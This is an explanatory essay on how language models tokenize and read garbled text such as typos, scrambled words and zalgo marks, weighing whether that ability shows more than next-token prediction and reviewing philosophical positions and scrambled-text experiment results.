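# Do language models that read garbled text do more than predict the next token?

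## What does a language model receive when the text is garbled?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often answer a question written in garbled text, which here means text with misspelled or scrambled words, invisible characters, or stacked accent marks. Some people take this ability as a sign that the models have learned robust internal representations of words, so that "doctro" leads to much the same thing inside the model as "doctor". Others reply that the models learned to predict the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain the ability. Both claims are about what happens between the input and the answer. The model receives the input as a list of numbers, each standing for a chunk of text, which differs a good deal from what is on the screen.

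### From text to tokens

The chunks are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary and gives every entry an ID number. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen widely used tokenizers and found vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

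Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. According to *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the builder of a BPE tokenizer splits a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly finds the most frequent adjacent pair and adds it to the vocabulary as a new token. To split a new text into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and merges the same pairs in the order they were learned.

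Suppose a toy tokenizer has six merges, applied in this order: o+r, r+o, d+o, c+t, ct+or and do+ctor. The word "doctor" starts as d/o/c/t/o/r. The first merge makes it d/o/c/t/or, the second does not apply, the third and fourth make it do/ct/or, the fifth makes it do/ctor, and the sixth makes it a single token. Real tokenizers do the same with tens or hundreds of thousands of merges.

Because merging depends on frequency, common words tend to become single tokens while rare ones stay in pieces. Common misspellings can become single tokens too. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built on web text with many instances of "teh" is more likely to have a single token for "teh" than one built on edited prose.

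A tokenizer with a token for every byte can turn any garbled text into a sequence of valid tokens, however strange, because any string breaks down into bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main model families by how they use bytes. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 build their whole vocabulary from bytes. The Gemma and Mistral models build theirs from whole characters and keep single bytes as a fallback.

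### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first looks up each token ID in a table and retrieves the matching row, called an embedding, which is a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Training sets the values in the table.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block (usually MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the vector that came in. Writing $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

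$$u_t = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t + \mathrm{MLP}(u_t).$$

The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is called the hidden state. Attention gives each position up to $t$ a weight based on how well a vector computed at $t$ matches one computed at that position, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A layer usually has many of these mechanisms, called attention heads, running in parallel. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

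If a tokenizer has cut a garbled word into three pieces, the position of the third piece can get information about the first two only through attention. Any assembly of the pieces into one word (detokenization) therefore has to start with attention.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at position $t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Those probabilities are its prediction for the token at position $t+1$.

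### What the training asks for

The first and by far the longest stage of training, pretraining, uses one task. The model gets a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The training loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 at that position, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The formula has no term for meaning or correct spelling, so where the training text has a typo, the loss falls when the model gives the typo a higher probability.

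Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised instruction tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but usually counts only the response tokens. Later stages, often using reinforcement learning, train the model to produce responses that people or automatic graders prefer.

Instruction tuning, the training phase after pretraining, changes how a model responds to odd input, but it may not give the model a new ability to read it. Zheng and colleagues gave models ordinary questions split into single characters. The base models (pretraining only) of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, two openly released families, replied in near-nonsense, with forms like "Yoou" and "haviin"; at most 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common English ones. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning. Yet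 some of the bad replies fitted the question. Asked for a recipe by someone who likes to host guests, a base model produced a mangled sentence about having guests at home. Zheng and colleagues favour the explanation that base models and assistants both pick up the content and also detect what look like spelling mistakes. On this account, the base model then continues in the same style, as a text predictor should, while the assistant does not. If so, a base model's garbled output is weak evidence that it failed to read the garbled input.

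### Kinds of garbling

People garble text in several ways, and all but one change the string, the sequence of characters that the computer stores.

| Kind | What happens to "doctor" | Does the string change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typo | doctro | Yes |
| Scrambling | dtcoor | Yes: same letters, new order |
| Invisible characters | looks like "doctor", with zero-width characters between the letters | Yes, though the screen may show no difference |
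| Zalgo marks | each letter carries a pile of marks | Yes: the letters stay in order, with marks between them |
| Letter substitution | d0ct0r, or a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin one | Yes |
| Cipher | qbpgbe (each letter moved 13 places) | Yes: every letter |
| Non-canonical tokenization | doctor, cut as do/ctor | No: only the cutting |

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters. In the invisible-character tests, they inserted several times as many invisible characters as there were visible ones.

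Let $\mathcal{T}(x)$ be the set of all token sequences that spell out the string $x$, and let $t_c$ be the one that the tokenizer produces. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines a non-canonical tokenization as any member of $\mathcal{T}(x)$ other than $t_c$. The string " cat", with its leading space, has four characters and can therefore be split into tokens in up to eight ways, and the number grows exponentially with length. A user typing into a chat window cannot produce this kind of garbling; an experimenter has to feed the model the token IDs directly. It is useful for research because it changes the tokens without changing the spelling.

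Zalgo text uses combining marks, which are separate characters that a screen draws on top of the letter before them. They are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, which also has ready-made accented letters such as "é". The most common combining marks are the 112 from U+0300 to U+036F. Unicode doesn't limit how many can follow one letter, so zalgo generators can add ten or thirty.

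Some tokenizers clean up text before splitting it into tokens, so the model may never receive the garbled form. Altıntaş and colleagues found that two of their fourteen tokenizers normalize or delete zero-width characters. They also trained fourteen models that differed only in the tokenizer and tested them on text in decorative Unicode characters, such as enclosed letters. Accuracy fell by an average of 53% relative to clean text. It fell by only 11% with the XGLM model's tokenizer, because that tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones.

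Zalgo text could also be cleaned before it reaches the model. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) describes the usual way to strip accents, which is to split every accented letter into a base letter and its marks, then delete everything that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark. Those two steps would turn zalgo text back into the clean sentence (and "café" into "cafe"). Someone who tests a commercial chatbot from outside usually cannot rule out such a step, which is one reason to prefer experiments on open models.

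### One word, garbled in several ways

Altıntaş and colleagues list how real tokenizers cut "doctor" and the typo "doctro":

| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, GPT-4o | doctor | doct / ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do / ct / ro |
| Comma | do / ctor | doc / tro |
| ByT5 (bytes only) | d / o / c / t / o / r | d / o / c / t / r / o |

Swapping two letters removes the whole-word token from the first two rows. In the third row, the number of tokens stays at two, but both tokens change. Only the byte tokenizer's output shows the typo as a human reader sees it, as two neighbours changing places. The toy tokenizer from above happens to split the misspelled word as Llama's does. With "r" and "o" swapped, the pair o+r never occurs, so the merges ct+or and do+ctor cannot apply.

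When a misspelled word is split into tokens, the pieces can be words with unrelated meanings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token, whose misspelling "youneg" is split into you/neg. To separate the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the split, the paper also forces each correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens as its misspelling, here y/oung.

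Scrambling a word changes its tokens even more. The toy tokenizer splits "dtcoor" into five tokens, d/t/c/o/or, none of which appear in the clean version. A real vocabulary would probably have some longer pieces, but almost certainly no entry for the whole string. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), an early test of GPT-4 on scrambled text, also stresses that scrambling drastically alters the tokens.

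Zalgo marks can greatly increase the token count. In UTF-8, each mark from U+0300 to U+036F takes two bytes, so an "h" with ten marks takes 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 bytes, and "doctor" with ten marks on every letter takes 126. The marks separate the letters, which blocks every merge that would build the word. A tokenizer with no merges for the marks would use 126 tokens for the word. A tokenizer with one token for each mark would use 66, and merges that join marks to each other could lower that number. The only measured figure at hand is anecdotal. In *The Zalgo Summoning*, an episode of the podcast The Glitchatorio, the data scientist Shiva Banasaz Nouri reports that OpenAI's online tokenizer gave 10 tokens for a 39-character sentence and about 1,300 for a zalgo version. This figure comes from one sentence and one generator, and a different generator setting would give a different number. It is plausible,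 though, because at two tokens per mark it implies about sixteen marks per character.

Small typos add few tokens, but they change which tokens the model receives. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that, across 110 prompt pairs with one small typo each, the GPT-2 tokenizer produced 1.08 times as many tokens on average for the prompt with the typo. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures the change in tokens with an edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean one. At a noise level of 0.1, noise on whole words gave a distance of 0.11 for the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama tokenizers, and noise on characters gave 0.66 to 0.71. Part of that gap probably arises because a change to any character damages the whole word. If the noise level means that one character in ten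 changes, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of being damaged. The distance is larger than 0.41, so a damaged word must on average require more than one token edit.

This ability is surprising because a text-only model can't see the letters under the marks in zalgo text, as a person can. It receives only ID numbers. Nothing in the number for "doctor" indicates that the word starts with the same four letters as the token "doct", so anything a model knows about how its tokens are spelled comes from training. Visual similarity doesn't help either, because a word with a Cyrillic "о" looks the same as the Latin one but has different bytes, and Firestone and colleagues point out that every tokenizer will therefore treat such look-alikes differently.

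Clean text poses a mild form of the same problem. Altıntaş and colleagues observe that Gemma 2's tokenizer has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", so even in ordinary training it helps a model to treat several token IDs as one word. But those variants are common in training text, and each appears as a single token where the word would be expected. The sequence do/ct/ro is much rarer, and "dtcoor" with many accents added may never have occurred before someone typed it.

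## What does "only next-token prediction" mean, and what would "more" mean?

The statement that a chatbot "only predicts the next token" can mean four things. Two are facts about how people build and run language models. The other two are claims about what goes on inside a model, and those facts don't establish them.

### Four senses of the phrase

The training sense refers to how the model learned. All the models in this debate learned by next-token prediction during pretraining. For a chatbot, that account is true but incomplete, because some of the post-training rewards whole responses.

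The output sense is about how the model writes. A program picks one token from the model's prediction and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. This is true as well, but it restricts a model less than people tend to assume. One can write any probability distribution over whole texts as a product of next-token probabilities,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

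so generating a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating all of it at once, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out. Someone typing an email also produces it one character at a time.

In the mechanism sense, "only next-token prediction" describes how the model arrives at its probabilities. People who use the phrase this way often picture the autocomplete on an old phone, which looks at the last few words and suggests whatever most often followed them. Whether a particular model works like that is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models or tasks.

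In the exclusion sense, "only" means that the model does nothing but predict the next token, so it has no internal representation of words, let alone any understanding of them.

Suppose a user types "Waht is the cpaital of Frnace?" and the chatbot answers "Paris". A sceptic might move from the training sense to the exclusion sense in four steps: the developers trained the model to predict the next token; so "Paris" is just a predicted token; so the model got to "Paris" by looking up what usually follows tokens like these; so nothing in the model stands for France. Each step sounds like a restatement of the one before, but the third doesn't follow from the first two, because neither the training task nor the form of the output determines how the model computes its answer. The fourth doesn't follow from the third, since a model might work out what usually follows by first representing France.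 *Against LLM Reductionism*, an online essay, argues more generally that next-token training profoundly shapes what models write, but that we don't know this is how they actually function.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Anthropic's research on how its Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Alexander reports that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating the curves. A table of which token usually follows which would describe this poorly. One mechanism in one model isn't direct evidence of how models read "Frnace", but it shows that the training and output senses can be true while the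 autocomplete picture is false.

### Positions that favour "only"

The most careful deflationary argument is about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e,i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that someone can use $e$ to convey. To understand is to recover $i$ from $e$. Intents are about things outside language, and the training text contains only expressions. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn $M$, however much data it gets.

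In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and becomes excellent at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and replaces one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she invented, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", since that reply has followed similar messages before. It fails when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. If a model's training data is all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program outputs, they think it unreasonable to expect the model to run a program correctly.

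A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and others gave the position its slogan, "stochastic parrots". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes their definition of a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, but adds that current models are surely more than that. *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, defends the slogan and complains that critics overlook the word "stochastic". The complaint is fair, because a system that recombines fragments at random, weighted by probability, will produce plenty of sentences that nobody has written before. Novelty alone therefore doesn't refute the description.

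The usual source for the claim about prediction is the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the chatbot built around it. When we give the bare model "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he writes, we are asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He calls it an engineering fact that such a model predicts the next token. He also denies that the bare model knows anything in the full sense of the word, because knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

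Shanahan does not accept the autocomplete picture, though. He says a model could not solve new reasoning problems by cutting and pasting fragments of its training set, and he finds it plausible that a large model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. One of his examples uses patterns of letters within words: after "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck". In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says readers have more than once taken the earlier paper as reductionist. He wants to restrict the use of words like "knows" and "believes". A finding that a model represents "doctor" the same way whether or not the user spelled it correctly would not contradict him.

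### Positions against "only"

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) challenge Shanahan's "engineering fact". They ask why a description of what a model really does should stop at prediction, when one could go lower and call it a number cruncher. Their answer is that developers optimized the number crunching for prediction. But developers then optimize the model for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning the description should include those functions too. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started developing it as one. They contrast it with WD-40, which many people use as a lubricant. Its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have reworked it for lubrication, so on this view it remains a water displacer.

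Shanahan had already considered post-training and thought it changed little. On his account, the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens, slightly skewed toward what human raters approve of. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a thing's function, and it hardly matters for garbled text. By the Play-Doh argument, a base model, which has had no post-training, is still just a next-token predictor. Yet Zheng and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that base models also pick up the content of broken-up questions. A change of function in post-training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models can read garbled text.

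Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's other argument is more relevant here. They imagine two systems trained on next-token prediction, one that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice. "It predicts the next token" is equally true of both, so it can't explain why the baseball system is good on no-hitters in the 1970s and bad on whisking eggs. The explanation has to include what each system has learned. Similarly, if one model can read "dtcoor" and another can't, the training task they share can't alone explain the difference.

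*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system lacks a capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra, or next-token predictions. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it only strikes strings with hammers. Such an argument works only with evidence that a system of that kind *cannot* implement the capacity. Rejecting the argument does not show that language models have word representations, just as having hammers and strings does not guarantee that a system can produce harmony.

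People often cite Ilya Sutskever to argue that next-token prediction can involve something more. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed the claim that a system trained to predict people could never surpass them. He reasoned that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the underlying reality that led someone to write it. The argument therefore depends on how well a model predicts. A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning shallow regularities before it has to capture anything about the writer or the world, and the argument doesn't establish how far any actual model has progressed.

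*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves a related mathematical result. If some test can distinguish a model's next $k$ tokens from real continuations, then the model's next-token loss can be lowered. So within the limits of the proof, if a model's loss can't be lowered any further, no such test can distinguish its continuations from real ones. This result is about outputs. Several different inner workings could produce the same outputs, and the theorem doesn't show which one a model has. Sutskever has since been less enthusiastic about existing models, telling Patel in November 2025 that their generalization might be inadequate, which could explain why they do better on evaluations than in actual use.

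The dispute has become more experimental in 2026. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns can explain what models do. They described rules of invented languages to several models and asked for text that followed the rules. They gave no sample outputs and chose rules for which familiar patterns in ordinary text would often point to a wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, OLMo, and a Llama base model, collecting 50 outputs for each model and rule. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The base model's outputs shifted in the right direction, but more weakly.

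This is good evidence against the autocomplete picture, at least as an account of everything models do. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction exists, and they explicitly do not claim human-like understanding. They also concede that if "pattern" can mean a pattern at any level of abstraction, then everything in their results is pattern matching. Reading "dtcoor" as "doctor" is pattern matching in that sense too, but the term doesn't specify what kind of pattern the model has learned.

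Other recent work points the opposite way. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) collects earlier findings in which seemingly competent models failed after a small change. Models that learned "A is B" in training often fail to produce "B is A", and minor changes in prompt formatting can drastically alter accuracy. The paper concludes that apparent reasoning may be retrieval of training responses based on surface features. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that models reason by pattern matching but finds that people do too, and considers it well suited to the open-ended causal problems of everyday life. It draws no strong conclusions about whether the best models contain abstract world models, because nobody outside the companies can inspect their internals. The same caution seems right for commercial chatbots that read zalgo text.

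### The argument from garbled text

The argument that reading garbled text proves a model does more than predict the next token seems to appear mainly in informal conversation. In the zalgo episode of The Glitchatorio, the host suggests that zalgo makes a model work harder because it is trying to create an internal representation of the text. Shiva Banasaz Nouri, the data scientist who counted the tokens, agrees, and later says that GPT-4o understood a short zalgo sentence well and replied in ordinary text. Neither offers evidence for the representation.

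*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) is the closest published work, though it studies a different kind of string: text that people find incomprehensible but that carries information across many different models. Models fine-tuned on instructions in this form followed instructions about as well as models fine-tuned on the natural versions. The paper concludes that the models comprehend such text by filtering out the noise and inferring a meaning from the remaining words. "Comprehend" is a strong word for that process, because the description would also fit a model that picks out a few legible fragments and guesses the rest from context.

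Set out in full, the zalgo argument would go something like this:

1. The zalgo version of a question shares few tokens with the clean version, and that exact token sequence almost certainly never occurred in training.
2. The model answers both versions correctly.
3. It could do this only by turning the garbled words into the same internal representations that it uses for the clean words. *(This is the weak premise.)*
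4. So the model has word representations that survive heavy garbling.
5. A system that only predicts the next token would not have such representations.
6. So the model does more than predict the next token.

Premise 1 is reasonable for heavy zalgo but false for common typos such as "teh". Premise 2 has to be measured. Premise 3 is weak because a model can reach the same answer from two inputs in different ways. In "Waht is the cpaital of Frnace?", the intact words and a few fragments may be enough to make "Paris" likely, even if the model never represents "France" as it would in a clean sentence. In Nouri's test, the model may not have needed to read any of the words under the marks. The sentence she used for her token count was a request for information about zalgo text. If she gave GPT-4o the same sentence, the marks alone would have revealed the topic, and the model could have given a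 sensible reply from that.

Whether premise 5 is true depends on the sense of "only". It is true by definition in the exclusion sense, but false, or at least unsupported, in the training sense, because nothing in the training task rules out word representations. So even if someone repaired premise 3, the conclusion would count against people who deny that models represent words at all, but not against Shanahan or Bender and Koller.

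*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern of argument, usually helpful to sceptics, called the robustness strategy. If a model has a capability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that capability is enough. When it fails on one of them, we should be less confident that the capability explains its successes elsewhere. The argument from zalgo reading runs in the opposite direction. The model succeeded where we would have expected a shallow system to fail, so we should be more confident that it has a deeper capability. Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, and how far our confidence should move depends on how well the competing explanations account for the same success.

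### Three explanations and what they predict

Take a model that reads "dtcoor" correctly. There are three main explanations of how it does this.

| Explanation | How the model gets from "dtcoor" to a sensible answer | What we should expect if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | It saw "dtcoor", or a close variant, in training. | Success follows how common the garbled form is in the training data. Truly new forms fail. |
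| Surface statistics | The fragments and the surrounding words make certain outputs likely. The model never forms the representation that it uses for "doctor". | Success depends on how far the context narrows the answer down. Success on one task need not carry over to another. |
| Shared representation | The model maps the fragments to the representation that it uses for "doctor", and later steps use it. | New forms often succeed. Most of what the model can do with "doctor" it can also do with "dtcoor", and interfering with the representation changes the answer. |

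The recall explanation is a modest version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that could hold any conversation by retrieving replies its programmers had stored in advance. Millière and Buckner propose treating "it is a Blockhead" as the null hypothesis about language models and testing whether evidence can refute it. That is a sensible starting point for garbled words, given how much misspelled text is on the internet, but "close variant" needs a fixed meaning. If "close" means sharing most of the tokens, the explanation makes predictions that could prove false. But if it covers any string a person would read as "doctor", no evidence could refute the explanation, and it assumes the mapping it was supposed to replace.

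*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines the idea that models pass on the meaning of human texts much as a library does. To check roughly whether the training data is responsible for some property of a model's output, it asks whether the model would reliably produce that property if the data had it, and reliably not produce it if the data lacked it. This test also works well for garbled text, where the question is whether a model whose training text contained no garbled words could still read them. If models read garbled words strictly by recall, it could not.

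Recall is mostly a claim about where the ability came from, while the other two explanations are about how it works, so they can overlap. A model that saw "teh" a million times in training may have learned to map it to its representation of "the". Recall and a shared representation would then both help explain why the model can read "teh". The explanations have different implications for forms that the model has never seen. It may also be that recall explains how models read the most common typos and something else explains how they read scrambled words.

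The shared-representation explanation requires the hidden states for "doctor" and "doctro" to have a common part that carries the identity of the word, and later layers to use that part. If the model got its answer from something else, the resemblance between the two states would be a by-product. The explanation can't require the states to be identical, because a base model that continues misspelled text in the same misspelled style must have some record of the spelling.

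All three explanations are compatible with next-token training. Suppose a training text says "I went to the doctro because I felt" and the next word is "sick". A model could give "sick" a higher probability by having seen nearly the same sentence before, by associating the pieces do/ct/ro and "felt" with words for illness, or by working out that the word is "doctor" and continuing from there. If all three routes give "sick" the same probability, the loss is the same, although working out the clean word may matter more for ideal prediction than for mediocre prediction. So learning from next-token prediction doesn't count against the shared-representation explanation, and evidence for a shared representation would not show that the model's abilities came from anything other than next-token training.

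### Recognizing a word and understanding it

The shared-representation explanation does not show that a model understands what it reads. An old-fashioned spell checker also maps every misspelling of "doctor" to the same internal entry, and nobody thinks it knows what a doctor is. It compares "doctro" with the entries in a dictionary, finds that "doctor" is the closest, and passes the corrected word to the rest of the program.

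In Bender and Koller's notation, reading garbled text means recovering a clean expression $e$ from a garbled one $e'$, and both are forms. Understanding means getting from $e$ to an intent $i$, which they argue a system can't learn to do by training on form. Their argument doesn't rule out the step from $e'$ to $e$. They allow that a system could perhaps learn some quite deep structure from form alone, and they accept that the internal vectors of neural networks capture similarities of meaning, though they regard these as a weak reflection of actual meaning. They could accept everything in the zalgo argument up to step 4 and keep their position.

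Whether a language model's representation of "doctor" is richer than a dictionary entry is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what one means by understanding. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object that the debate treats meaning and understanding as single things that a model either has or lacks. They think there are several kinds, and that language models acquire a structural kind, which consists of how expressions relate to one another. They would count connecting "dtcoor" to everything the model has learned about "doctor" as part of real understanding, but Bender and Koller would not. No experiment on misspelled words can decide between these views, because they agree about what the model does and differ over whether to call it understanding.

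### What would count as evidence against each view

Bender and Koller name some tests that a model of pure form should fail, such as counting the jumping dogs in a photograph after training on text and photographs with no connection between the two. They seem to give little weight to success on text tasks. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences, and admit that if these became as accurate as ordinary systems, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of their argument could say the same about any text task, including reading zalgo. Their argument also applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they exempt systems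 that learn from data in which people have marked how pieces of text relate in meaning. The post-training of a modern chatbot arguably goes beyond pure form.

Other deflationary positions are easier to test. Finding a shared representation that a model uses for garbled words it has never seen would count heavily against the strong parrot hypothesis, as Zimmerman and colleagues state it. Shanahan's standard for reasoning is demanding but clear. To fully trust a bare model's arguments, he writes, one would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism inside it that is faithful to logic. The equivalent for garbled text would be to find the parts of a model that assemble the broken word and show that the answer depends on them. But no discovery about the inside of a text-only model would meet his standard for belief, because he ties belief to contact with the world.

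People who think that models have robust word representations should also be able to say what would change their minds. Failures to read garbled text are the obvious candidate, but they can have other causes. *Deflating Deflationism* attributes models' trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" to the way the tokenizer splits the word, much as we would attribute a misread sign to poor eyesight. Any failure to read zalgo text could be explained the same way, sometimes correctly. But suppose a model can answer a question about a garbled word and can't translate that same word, split into the same tokens, though it does both easily with the clean word. Tokenization can't explain that difference. Such a pattern across many words would be evidence for surface statistics and against a shared representation.

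Interpreting a model's internals still requires judgment. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a pattern can be real and explanatory without matching any single mechanism, so failing to find a single "doctor" component would not refute the shared-representation explanation. It also warns that a sufficiently flexible interpretability tool can find structure that isn't there. A researcher who trains such a tool to extract "doctor" from the hidden state for "dtcoor" may be measuring how well the tool itself unscrambles words. Stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden state and checking whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts.

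## How much garbling can models read, from scrambled letters to zalgo text?

The zalgo argument assumes that a model answers the garbled question as well as the clean one, which has to be tested. Researchers have tested this with scrambled letters, typos and invisible characters. The results range from almost no drop in performance to almost complete failure, depending on the model and the kind and amount of garbling.

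### Scrambled letters

In the best-known early test, *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), a University of Tokyo team scrambled sentences from news stories and gave them to GPT-4 and a range of older or smaller models. A model that had seen a story in training might recite a sentence from a few clues without reading the scrambled words. To reduce that risk, the team used only questions from 17 March to 4 August 2023 from RealtimeQA, a weekly news quiz. These dates are all later than the one in the name of the GPT-4 version they tested, 14 March.

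The researchers scrambled words in three ways. The harshest method put all the letters of a word in random order, and the researchers applied it to 20%, 50% or 100% of the words. A milder method kept the first letter in place. The mildest kept both the first and last letters in place, as in the popular examples of typoglycemia. None of the methods changed numerals.

The models had to restore 418 scrambled sentences in one task and answer 346 multiple-choice questions in another. Each question came with a scrambled sentence as evidence, but the question and its options were spelled normally.

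The team scored the first task by edit distance, counted here in characters instead of tokens. "Dtcoor" is two replacements away from "doctor". The recovery rate is the share of that distance that the model removes:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{before}}$ is the distance from the original sentences to the scrambled ones, and $D_{\text{after}}$ is the distance from the originals to the model's restored versions. With every word fully scrambled, the sentences were on average about 134.7 edits from the originals, a figure calculated from the published scores. GPT-4's restored versions were on average 5.47 edits away. That gives (134.7 − 5.47) / 134.7, or 95.9%.

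GPT-4 scored above 95% in every condition except the easiest, where only 20% of the words were scrambled and it scored 93.8%. It left fewer errors there, 1.69 edits per sentence, but the sentences started only about 27 edits from the originals, so each remaining error lowered the score more.

On the questions, GPT-4 got 97.69% right with clean evidence and 93.35% with every word scrambled. Those numbers flatter it, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right without reading the evidence. As a control, the team replaced the letters of the evidence with random letters. GPT-4 still got 62.14% right, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, presumably because some options were more plausible than others and the numerals had survived. The team's second metric, relative performance gain, subtracts this baseline:

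$$\frac{93.35-62.14}{97.69-62.14}=\frac{31.21}{35.55}\approx 87.8\%$$

So a fully scrambled sentence helped GPT-4 about seven-eighths as much as a clean one. The five best models compare as follows, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Recovery rate, first and last letters kept | Recovery rate, all letters scrambled | Relative gain on questions, first and last letters kept | Relative gain on questions, all letters scrambled |
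| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Falcon-180b | 82.7% | below 0 | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71.3% | below 0 | 75.0% | 34.3% |

All five models could read typoglycemia, where only the inner letters of each word are scrambled, fairly well. They differed more when all the letters were scrambled. When Llama-2-70b tried to restore fully scrambled sentences, its output was about 181 edits from the originals, further away than the scrambled input. Yet fully scrambled sentences still helped it answer questions, giving a third of the benefit that normal sentences gave.

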